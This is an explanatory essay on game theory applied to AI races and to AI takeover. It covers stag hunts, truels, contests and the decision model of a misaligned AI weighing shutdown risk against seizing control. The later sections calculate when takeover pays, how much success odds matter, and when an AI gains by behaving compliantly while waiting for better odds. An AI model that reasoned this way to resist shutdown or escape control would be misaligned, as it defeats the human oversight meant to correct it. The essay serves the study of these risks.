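# Why a rational AI might decline to compete, and how one rogue superintelligence could upset a balance of power

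## Games, contests and the choice not to play

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Strategists have long used it to analyse arms races and nuclear deterrence, and researchers now apply it to powerful AI systems and to the states and companies that build them. A capable agent with purely selfish aims will often do best by staying out of a contest, since fighting uses up resources and winning one fight may only lead to another. Yet a single agent that gains from competing may be enough to undo everyone else's restraint. According to *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), peace between people and a powerful AI is stable only if the AI expects a confrontation to leave it worse off.

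A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rogue AI system pursues its own ends, and no person or state directs it or can call it back. A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no party can overpower all the others, so all of them survive. The question of why a rational AI might decline to compete has practical interest well short of superintelligence, because AI systems now act as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision and often in large teams. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the game theory of AI races, cites opinion polls that an AI agent looked up for him or her.

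### Two games about restraint

A game has players, moves open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, whatever the player cares about. A player's best response is the move that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If every player's move is a best response to the others' moves, the combination is a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing its move alone.

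*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. Two friends have different favourite coffee shops, but each would rather have company than better coffee. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and finding them does not settle which one the players will reach. The analysis is simpler if a player has a dominant strategy, a move that gives that player the best result whatever the others do.

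The table shows two games side by side, with payoffs from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). Each number is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the same table applies to the other player.

| Move | Prisoner's dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma: other defects | Stag hunt: other hunts stag | Stag hunt: other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (hunt stag) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
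| Defect (hunt hare) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts the story that later gave it its name, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Confessing, which counts as defecting, yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. It is therefore the dominant choice, and two rational players end with 2 each when they could have had 3. An unenforceable agreement to cooperate does not help, because each side still gains by breaking it.

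The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's remark about hunters who need one another to bring down a deer, though any of them could catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects his partner to stay at his post does best to stay too, since his share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. Hunting stag together is therefore an equilibrium, and restraint lasts once both players believe in it. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and it is the safe one because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, he needs to be at least three-quarters sure of his partner before the stag is worth the risk. Because the choice depends on this confidence, the game is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma.

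A larger hunting party is harder to trust. If the hunt fails unless everyone takes part, a hunter with ten companions, each 97 per cent reliable, has about a 74 per cent chance that all ten will do so, which is just too low to make joining worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a lake that a single polluter would spoil.

Repeated play can turn the first game into the second. Suppose the two players of the prisoner's dilemma will probably meet again, and each can either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. The outcome depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A constant chance of another round works the same way, and Skyrms sets that chance at 0.6. Two conditional cooperators then expect a total of 7.5 each.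 A permanent defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later one, for an expected total of 7, so defecting is no longer the better choice against a cooperator. If the chance of another round is below 0.5, defecting has the higher expected payoff and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Even at 0.6, a conditional cooperator who meets a permanent defector gets 4, but would have got 5 by defecting from the start. To justify cooperating, a player therefore has to think it at least two-thirds likely that the other is also a conditional cooperator. Repetition helps by removing the temptation to defect against a conditional cooperator, but each player still has to trust that the other is one.

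### Which game is the AI race?

Much of the argument over whether states could agree not to build superintelligence is about which of these games they are playing. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks any such agreement would be extremely unstable because the prize for breaking it is so large. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that a prize of that size makes the race ruinous for the racers. Rivals would have reason to attack before the project was finished, and a system able to beat every army would be a mortal danger to its own builders if they lost control of it. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. This is a stag hunt in which holding back is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance of its rival doing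 the same. The result depends on these numbers, and someone who values victory highly enough will get a different game.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates the level of risk at which the race becomes a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the harm if the winner loses control, and q the chance of that happening. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is less than zero when q is greater than W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10 per cent. If D and W are equal, it is 50 per cent.

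The harm from losing the race does not appear in that formula, because a state whose rival holds back has no defeat to fear. But the greater that harm, the surer a state must be that its rival will hold back before it chooses to do the same.

Both of these models treat the rivals as equals. Roussel and colleagues instead give one state a lead, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe while pausing carries none. For some values of the lead and of the harm from catastrophe, they find an outcome they call subversion, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

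### The security dilemma

States may compete even if none of them wants anything the others have. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, and everyone can end up worse off. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended. In a stag hunt, the security dilemma gives players another reason to hunt hare instead of cooperating.

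The severity of the dilemma depends above all on how much a party loses if it is cheated. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what the other side does instead of striking at the first ambiguous sign of a threat. By the same reasoning, an AI system that nobody could easily destroy or shut down might be able to wait. But Jervis points out that a party that is safe because it is stronger than most of the others is also in a position to exploit them, which makes the weaker parties apprehensive. He adds that even leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors. The same worry would apply to an AI system whose goals might change with its next round of training.

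*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both of these games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how parties enforce agreements with no authority above them. That warning seems right, because a table with two moves for each side leaves out inspection, bargaining and partial compliance. Such a table can still show what a player would have to believe for restraint to be its best move.

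### What counts as abstaining

Unlike the previous two games, the optional prisoner's dilemma lets a player stay out. Each player may cooperate, defect or stay out, and if either stays out, both receive a fixed amount between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that amount is 2.5 in the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting is no longer dominant, because against a defector it pays 2 and staying out pays 2.5. Mutual abstention replaces mutual defection as an equilibrium. When the other player takes part, joining in is worthwhile only if that player is more than 25% likely to cooperate.

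An agent abstains when it declines to enter a contest and takes the payoff of staying out, which economists call the outside option. In *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (2018), this payoff is the same whatever the other player does, which distinguishes abstaining from cooperating, surrendering, hiding and biding one's time. An agent that cooperates has entered the game, and its partner can cheat it. An agent that surrenders gives up something it holds, and what it keeps depends on the winner. An agent that hides conceals its strength or aims, which it can do while competing. An agent that bides its time still intends to try for the prize later.

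These differences lie in the agent's plans and payoffs, so an observer may not see them. An AI system that makes no bid for power could be abstaining, hiding or waiting, and its conduct alone would not show which. The theoretical literature also uses "opting out" somewhat loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers mean going it alone, like a baboon that grooms itself instead of trading favours, while others mean sitting out one game to find a better partner for the next. The second meaning is closer to waiting.

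Taken strictly, the definition also excludes much of what people call staying out of the AI race. A state that pauses its superintelligence programme has not abstained, because its fate still depends on whether its rival continues. Abstaining requires an outside option that the winner of the contest cannot take away. Such an option exists in many ordinary contests, but it is much less clear whether one would exist alongside a superintelligence intent on control.

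Where players can opt out, that option can change how the remaining players behave. Szabó and Hauert (2018), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, simulated populations of cooperators, defectors and "loners", who opt out for a small fixed payoff. The loners kept defection from taking over, and the three types displaced one another in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Defectors do well while most players cooperate. Once defectors are common, players do better by staying out, and once most stay out, cooperation can start again.

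### When to enter

The basic rule for entering a contest compares two sums. An agent that cares only about its average payoff should compete only if

(chance of winning × prize) − cost > outside option.

The cost is what the agent gives up to compete, whether it wins or loses. Rasmusen (2017), in *Odd, Enter; Even, Out*, applies the rule to politicians who might challenge a party leader. The leadership is worth 100, a challenge has a cost of 40, staying out yields 0, and all contestants are equally likely to win. A lone challenger has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, and so should challenge. If challenging meant losing a job worth 15, the same politician would do better to stay out.

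If there is a second rival, it can wait and then fight the winner. The first challenger now has to win twice, which happens one time in four, so its expected gain is 0.25 × 100 − 40 = −15. Each rival would prefer the other to go first, so neither attacks the leader, although a single rival would have.

This can hold even when the rivals are stronger than the leader. Suppose each rival has a 60 per cent chance of beating the leader and an even chance against the other rival. The first challenger's expected payoff is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 40 = −10. Rasmusen shows that a leader weaker than every rival can, in some circumstances, go unchallenged. Strength raises an agent's chance of winning, but the agent must still face whoever would challenge the winner next, and an able agent will often have better options outside the contest.

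People only roughly follow the rule that they should keep entering a contest until it pays about as well as staying out. In *Endogenous entry in contests*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010) had volunteers choose fifty times between a fixed payment and a contest in which they spent money for a chance at a prize. When the prize was large, too few people entered, and entrants earned about 10 per cent more than those who stayed out. When the prize was small, too many entered and they spent too much, so they earned about 5 per cent less than they would have by staying out, while taking more risk. With experience, excess entry and overspending in the small-prize contest both fell, but neither had disappeared after fifty rounds.

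## Three classic models in which staying out wins

In Rasmusen's leadership contest, a challenger holds back because whoever wins the first fight must then win another. The truel, a duel among three people, is the classic model of this problem. Players can also gain by staying out of contests where everyone spends money to win a prize, and out of groups that pay for something all their members share.

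### The truel

Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* dates the problem to a 1946 book of puzzles. In his version, the contestants shoot at one another's balloons, so a hit only puts a player out of the game. Flitney and Abbott's *Quantum two and three person duels* works through a standard example, drawing on game theorist D. Marc Kilgour's analysis, published in the 1970s. Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob two times in three, and Charles always. They fire in that order, repeatedly, until one is left. Each may shoot at either rival or into the air, and each wants only to be the sole survivor.

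To find Alice's best move, it helps to start with the duel that follows once one player is out. If the player who fires first hits with chance x and the other hits with chance y, the first player wins with chance

x / (x + y − xy).

If Alice fires first, she therefore has a 3/7 chance of winning a duel with Bob. Her chance against Charles is 1/3, because she gets only one shot.

While all three are alive, Bob and Charles shoot at each other, since each would rather face Alice in the final duel. Suppose Alice begins by firing in the air. Bob then hits Charles two times in three, and Alice has the first shot at Bob. If Bob misses, Charles hits him, and Alice has one shot at Charles. Her chance of survival is (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or about 40 per cent.

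If she aims at Charles and hits him, Bob gets the first shot at her. Her chance of surviving that shot and then winning the duel is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. If she misses Charles, she is in the same position as if she had fired in the air. Her overall chance is (1/3 × 1/7) + (2/3 × 25/63) = 59/189, or 31 per cent. Aiming at Bob is even worse, because if she hits him, Charles is certain to hit her. Her overall chance is then 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or 26 per cent.

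| Alice's first shot | Alice survives | Bob survives | Charles survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the air | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| At Charles | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| At Bob | 26% | 25% | 48% |

When Alice makes her best move, Charles, who never misses, is the least likely to survive because he fires last and is the player Bob most wants to remove. Alice gains because nobody has a reason to shoot at her yet and she will have the first shot in the duel. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) cites a similar remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that a player who passes gives an opponent who cares about survival no reason to shoot back.

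Strictly speaking, though, Alice is waiting rather than abstaining. She stays in the contest and will shoot as soon as one rival is gone.

The result does not depend on those particular accuracies. In *Truels and strategies for survival* (2019), Dorraki, Allison and Abbott simulated a million truels for each pair of accuracies for Alice and Bob, with Charles as a perfect shot. Firing in the air greatly widened the range of accuracies in which the weakest player was the most likely to survive.

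### When holding fire stops working

When Alice fires in the air, she relies on Bob to hit Charles, so Bob has to be a reasonably good shot. Suppose Charles never misses. If Alice hits 10 per cent of the time and Bob 20 per cent, she survives 15.1 per cent of the time by firing in the air and 16.5 per cent by shooting at Charles. If Bob hits more than about 38 per cent of the time, firing in the air is best for Alice however well she shoots. Below that level, she may do better to shoot at Charles. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral also find two equilibria, one in which the weakest player fires in the air and one in which everyone aims at their strongest opponent.

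Passing also helps her only if the order of fire is fixed. Archetti explains in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* that if chance decides who shoots next, passing only repeats the existing situation, while a hit on the strongest player moves her into a better duel. The worst shot can still do best in this version. With accuracies of 80, 60 and 40 per cent, the players' chances of winning are 30, 33 and 37 per cent respectively. In Ferguson's fixed-order version, where passing is useful, the same 40 per cent shot wins 48 per cent of the time.

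The other players may hold fire too. If all three are perfect shots, whoever shoots first removes one rival and becomes the only target of the other. Flitney and Abbott conclude that with unlimited rounds nobody wants to shoot first, and all three survive.

This peace breaks down when the players know which round is the last. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, study players who never miss and who want first to survive and then to have as few surviving rivals as possible. With a fixed number of rounds, there is no equilibrium in which everyone holds fire, because the last player to fire need not fear a reply and the others can foresee this from the start. If the players take turns over two or more rounds, all the shooting happens in the first two rounds and only one player survives. According to *Backward induction is not robust*, the players may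 never shoot if the number of rounds has no upper limit, even though the truel is certain to end at some point.

Bossert and his co-authors find that an enforceable agreement can keep all three players alive if the rules have them fire simultaneously. If they take turns, two of them could do better by agreeing to shoot the third. A player can also make himself safer by disarming. *Truel in the Sun* (2020), a column on the work of Kilgour and Steven Brams, describes three players who never miss and have one bullet each. The first to shoot should fire into the air, because with no bullet left he threatens nobody, and the other two then fight each other.

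The weakest player's advantage also disappears if the stronger two can wait for her to act. If their turns come before hers, and three passes in a row end the game with no winner, there are equilibria in which the stronger two pass and leave her to shoot at one of them. With accuracies of 80, 90 and 100 per cent, the most accurate player can win three times in four.

A weapon that hits both rivals at once changes the game more directly. If Charles has one in the original example, he eliminates both rivals whenever Bob misses. Alice's chance of winning after firing in the air then falls from 40 to 29 per cent, and Charles's rises from 22 to 33 per cent. She should still leave Charles to Bob, who is the better shot. But if Bob hit less than half the time, she would do better to shoot at Charles herself, however poor her aim. Among perfect shots, this weapon removes the reason to hold fire,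 because it leaves no survivor to take revenge. Archetti similarly lists harm to bystanders among the realistic assumptions that can remove the evolutionary advantage of the weak.

### Contests with a cost of entry

A player holds back in the truel because of who will shoot next, but stays out of a Tullock contest because too many others want the same prize. Each player's chance of winning a Tullock contest is its share of everyone's total spending, and the losers do not get their money back. The model is named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who was interested in rent-seeking, which means spending money to obtain a privilege such as a monopoly. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces the model to his work of 1967 and 1974, and notes that economists also use it to study research races, advertising and elections.

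Suppose n equal players compete for a prize worth V. If the others spend S in total, a player who spends x expects to gain

V × x / (x + S) − x.

It should go on spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by only one unit, which happens when V × S / (x + S)² = 1. If all players spend the same amount, each spends V(n − 1)/n². Each expects winnings of V/n, and so nets

V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n².

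The payoff falls with the square of the number of players because each newcomer lowers everyone's chance of winning and raises total spending. The table uses a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 5.

| Players | Each spends | Each nets before entry cost | Each nets after entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | −1 |

A fifth player would lose 1 by entering, so it does better by staying out. In general, players enter as long as the number of entrants is at most √(V / entry cost), which is about 4.5 here. The four who enter spend 75 on competing and 20 on entry, using up 95 of a prize worth 100.

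This calculation does not determine which four players enter. If the players decide one after another, the first four enter. If all five decide at once and cannot coordinate, each enters with a probability of about 91 per cent in the symmetric equilibrium. All five then enter about 60 per cent of the time, and when they do, each loses 1.

The cost also has to deter a player before it enters. Once a fifth player has paid the 5, it will stay and compete, because competing is worth 4 and leaving is worth nothing. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) applies a similar test to contestants who have already entered. They continue only if their expected payoff from continuing is at least zero.

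Even with no entry cost, a player may stay out if its effort costs much more than its rivals' effort. Suppose effort costs two players 1 per unit each, and together they supply 50 units. A third player's first unit of effort would win about one-fiftieth of the prize, a share worth 2. If effort costs that player more than 2 per unit, it stays out. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives the general rule for three players: a player stays out if its cost of effort, divided by the value it puts on the prize, is greater than the sum of the other two players' ratios. With only two players, both always take part. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) has a similar cutoff for larger groups, in which players who value the prize too little get no share.

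The V/n² formula fails if players move in turn and see what earlier ones have spent. When all players move at the same time, it takes ten of them to spend a combined 90 per cent of the prize's value. When they move in turn, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests*, a few players are enough to spend almost all of it. Later entrants can therefore expect less than the formula suggests.

It also fails if a small lead in spending brings a large lead in the chance of winning. Economists model this by raising each player's spending to a power r before calculating its share. With r = 1.5, two players net 12.5 each, but three would net nothing even before paying to enter, so the third stays out. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that if r is above 2 for every player, there is no equilibrium in which each spends a definite amount. Competing would be worthwhile only for a player with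 a share above half, and two players cannot both have that. A lone player would cut its spending towards zero, which would give its rivals a reason to come back. The theory therefore does not settle who stays out when winning depends on being slightly ahead.

Participants often overspend in Tullock contests, as they did in Morgan and colleagues' experiment, so entering can be even less attractive than the theory implies. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) replaced participants according to their performance and found that competition became less intense.

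### Public goods with a way out

In a public goods game, the members of a group decide whether to pay into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, and the group then divides it equally, including among those who paid nothing. In 2002, Hauert, De Monte, Hofbauer and Sigmund added loners, like those in Szabó and Hauert's simulations, with a fixed income of σ. If S players take part and k of them each pay in 1, the payoffs are:

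- a defector gets r × k/S;
- a cooperator gets r × k/S − 1;
- a loner gets σ.

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) adds that a player who finds no one else taking part has to live as a loner too.

Suppose groups have up to five players, with r = 3 and σ = 1. If all five cooperate, each nets 2, which is more than a loner's income of 1. One defector among four cooperators gets 2.4 while the cooperators get 1.4 each, so defection spreads. Once everyone defects, they all get nothing, so players leave to earn the loner's income and the groups shrink.

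Cooperating earns more than defecting when the group is small enough. A cooperator in a group of five gets back only three-fifths of each unit it contributes, but in a pair it gets back one and a half units. Cooperating in a pair is therefore better whatever the partner does, and two cooperators earn 2 units each, twice a loner's income. Loners then rejoin, and the groups grow until defecting earns more again.

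This cycle depends on several conditions. The loner's income must be above zero, or nobody would leave a group of defectors, and below r − 1, or nobody would join a group of cooperators. The factor r must be smaller than the number of players in a full group, since otherwise players would get back at least as much as they paid in and nobody would gain by defecting. It must also be greater than 2, because otherwise paying in brings no advantage even in a pair. When r is 2 or less, the population keeps returning to loners after only brief bursts of cooperation.

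Cooperation survives in this model, but on average the players earn no more than the σ they would each get if everyone stayed out. The usual version assumes that strategies spread when they earn more than the average, so the share of loners rises when the average payoff is below σ and falls when it is above. Over a full cycle that share returns to where it began, which means the average payoff over the cycle is exactly σ. Biologists call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is.

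Experiments with people give the model some support. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports that in early experiments, the option to leave made groups smaller, and cooperation rose and fell over time. In a later experiment, 90 students at Wenzhou University played repeatedly in groups of five, and cooperators, defectors and loners all persisted.

The cycle depends on how players learn and whom they meet. *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* places players on a grid, where they interact with their neighbours. Loners cannot make cooperation stable there, but substantial numbers of cooperators survive without punishment or reputation. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) uses players that learn from their own rewards through a simple machine-learning method. At first many of them become loners, which earns the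 highest reward at that stage. Defectors almost disappear, cooperation recovers, and the population stops cycling and settles at roughly equal numbers of cooperators and loners.

Like any outside option, the loner's income protects a player only if the others cannot take it.

### A player far stronger than the rest

Passing works for Alice because the two stronger players target each other, but it would hurt Charles. If he survives until his first turn, shooting Bob gives him a two-thirds chance of winning, because he then has to survive only one shot from Alice. Passing would give Bob another shot at him and cut that chance to two-ninths at best.

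The strongest player avoids this problem if his lead is large enough. When Alice hits 10 per cent of the time and Bob 20 per cent, both aim at Charles first, but he still wins 65 per cent of the time. Archetti finds that in a random-order truel, the weakest player can have better odds than the strongest only if she is more than about 41 per cent as accurate as he is. In a league imagined by Amengual and Toral, where every possible trio plays a random-order truel, the most accurate players won most often. When the order was fixed, players who hit about 55 per cent of the time did best.

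More rivals make things worse for the strongest player, because they all aim at it, even without a formal coalition. A player might therefore prefer to be weaker. In Ferguson's model, three players choose their accuracies in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, and then fight a truel with a random firing order. The first chooses 50 per cent, the second 100 per cent and the third just under 50 per cent, and the third has the best chance of winning, at about 42 per cent. But if weaker players always fire first, the last to choose takes perfect accuracy and again wins about 42 per cent of the time. Whether weakness is an advantage depends on the rules, and a player that cannot rule out an unseen stronger rival does not know whether it is the strongest player or a weaker one.

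In Tullock contests, the weaker player is usually the one that stays out. Suppose the prize is 100, entry costs 5, and effort costs a strong player a tenth of what it costs its only rival. If both enter, the strong player nets about 78 and the weak one loses about 4. The weak player therefore stays out, and the strong one can take the prize for little more than the entry cost. Competing is then worth about 95 to the strong player, up from 78, so it would stay out only for an alternative worth about that much.

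The public goods game shows more clearly why a very strong player might leave others alone. A player that could earn 3 by itself, when a fully cooperative group would give it 2, would have no reason to join, whatever the others did. A superintelligence might be in that position if it could get everything it wanted without people's help. But the loner's income in the model takes nothing the other players need, whereas a real system would need energy, materials and space that others may already be using.

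## When an AI facing shutdown gains by holding back

A player who stays out of a Tullock contest keeps what it has, but humans may shut down an AI system they control however well it behaves. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov works out when such a system would do better to seize control than to live with that risk. The AI in the model is misaligned, which here means that its goals give it no reason to avoid harming or overruling people.

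### Staying under control or taking over

Time passes in periods. The AI receives a reward r for each period in which it operates, and it discounts the future by a factor γ. After each period there is a chance p that people shut it down for good, and from then on it receives nothing. The next period's reward is therefore worth γ(1 − p)r today, because the AI both discounts it and may not be running to collect it. Adding up all the periods gives the value of staying under control:

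r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If the AI takes over instead, it pays a one-off cost C and goes without this period's reward. It then collects r in every later period with no risk of shutdown. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, so its value is

−C + γr / (1 − γ).

The confrontation incentive, Δ, is the value of taking over minus the value of staying:

Δ = −C + γr / (1 − γ) − r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

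The AI gains by taking over if Δ is positive and by holding back if Δ is negative. This is the same rule that determines whether to enter a contest. Here the outside option is life under human control, which people can take away.

If r = 1, every value is measured in periods' worth of reward. For an AI with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801) = 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C, so takeover is better if C is below 48.75. For a second AI with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the two values are 5.26 and 9 − C, so C must be below 3.74. The second AI faces ten times the risk of shutdown but would give up much less reward to escape it, because it discounts future reward more heavily.

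The table adds Saklakov's example of a very short-sighted AI, and two further cases that change one number in the first example.

| γ | p | Value of staying | Value of takeover before cost | Takeover pays if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 90.99 | 999 | 908.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | never |

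The short-sighted AI would not take over even if it lost only this period's reward by doing so, because it values later rewards too little to make up for that loss.

Whether an AI gains from takeover also depends on its patience, γ. If takeover has no cost, the AI gains from it when γ is above 1/(1 + √p). That threshold is about 0.91 for a shutdown chance of 1 per cent and 0.76 for 10 per cent. A higher cost raises the threshold, but Saklakov proves that it stays below 1 if p is above zero and the cost is finite. As γ approaches 1, the value of staying levels off at 1/p, while the value of a future without shutdown grows without limit.

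These thresholds are hard to reconcile with another of Saklakov's claims, that a misaligned AI, whatever its goals, will with rare exceptions have a positive incentive to take over. The AI with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1 is as misaligned as any other in the model, yet it should hold back if takeover costs 5. The cost of takeover and the AI's impatience can be enough to deter it, even though misalignment removes one reason for restraint.

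### A takeover that might fail

The assumption of certain success matters a great deal. As an extension of Saklakov's model, let s be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and suppose that the AI pays C either way and gets nothing more if it fails. Taking over is then worth

s × γr / (1 − γ) − C.

In the first example, if making an attempt doesn't itself reduce the AI's payoff, the attempt is worth 99s, where s is the chance of success. This must be more than 50.25, so the AI needs a success chance above about 51 per cent. In the second example, it needs 58 per cent. If making an attempt reduces the payoff by 20, the requirement in the first example rises to 71 per cent.

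A smaller threat of shutdown makes the AI more cautious. At p = 0.001, the AI in the first example would need to be 92 per cent sure of success even if the attempt carried no penalty of its own, because it has a long and fairly safe future to lose. Greater patience makes it less cautious. With γ = 0.999 and p = 0.01, a 9 per cent chance of success is enough.

Some philosophers have made a similar point without the numbers. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that being a billionaire would help with many aims, but trying to become one may still be a bad idea because it takes time and might fail. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, would most like to see calculations for an AI that has only a limited chance of success and would lose a lot by failing. Such calculations, like the 51 per cent figure, depend on an assumption about what the AI wants. An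 AI that valued a second century of operation less than the first would need better odds.

Waiting can also be the better choice when success is uncertain but becomes more likely with time. In Saklakov's model, the AI should take over at once or never, because delay prolongs the risk of shutdown without bringing any advantage. Suppose instead that the AI in the first example has a 60 per cent chance of success now and will have a 90 per cent chance in ten periods, and that trying has no cost. Trying now is worth 59.4, never trying is worth 50.25, and waiting ten periods before trying is worth about 82, even allowing for the chance that people shut it down first. During those ten periods, it would behave just like an AI with a negative Δ.

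### Would most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown?

Saklakov's AI avoids shutdown because it would receive no reward afterwards. Saklakov argues that AI systems with many different goals would have the same reason to avoid it, and relies on a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The theorem is about agents that move between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as it can.

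Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. If we assign four different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on. With a thousand states, shutdown would be best in one arrangement in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

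The general theorem applies when one set of options contains a copy of another, with the states relabelled. Under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements of the rewards then favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues define power in a related way, as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged across many reward functions and excluding the reward for that state. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

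This is weaker than Saklakov's version, in which the exceptions are vanishingly rare. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the theorem, under assumptions about symmetry, covers most reward functions but not all. The more powerful option is also not always the better one. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the first is the best choice only a third of the time and the second two-thirds of the time.

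The theorem also concerns perfect decision-makers, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later extended the argument to a range of non-optimal agents. But according to *The Veto Variable*, it is still an open question whether today's leading AI systems treat shutdown as a loss at all. Turner has also since argued that trained systems do not aim at reward.

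Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the states it can reach. The paper replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go, there is an easy way to retire a dangerous AI. If they would not, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

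Thorstad also doubts that shuffling rewards reveals much about an agent that has learned its values. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her did not get that preference from a random shuffle. Being able to blackmail or murder her as well makes no difference, although each extra crime increases the number of shuffles in which he would harm her. Even an agent that avoids shutdown need not want to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

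The Dreamland objection seems strong, since the number of states depends on how the modeller chooses to divide up the world. It weakens Saklakov's calculation less, because that calculation starts from an AI that definitely loses by being shut down, but it makes it harder to say how many AI systems would be like that.

Tarsney defends part of the original idea. We often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. An agent that would be happy with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the means to bring about the few good ones. But the ability to bring about nearly any outcome would be useful for almost any goal, so it would tempt most agents unless taking power had major drawbacks or their prospects without it were already very good. Tarsney adds that the argument is much less useful for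 predicting how AI systems would behave in a world of many powers, where none could hope for that much control.

### Shutdown as useful advice

To represent an aligned AI, Saklakov makes C so large that Δ is always negative, and concludes that the AI will never take over. That follows from the assumption, but does not explain how anyone could give an AI such an aversion. A one-off penalty is also a weak safeguard, because for a patient enough AI, the future gains from a takeover will outweigh any finite C. Saklakov also mentions making the AI's reward very negative in the periods after an unauthorised takeover. This should work better, since greater patience would increase the loss as well as the gain.

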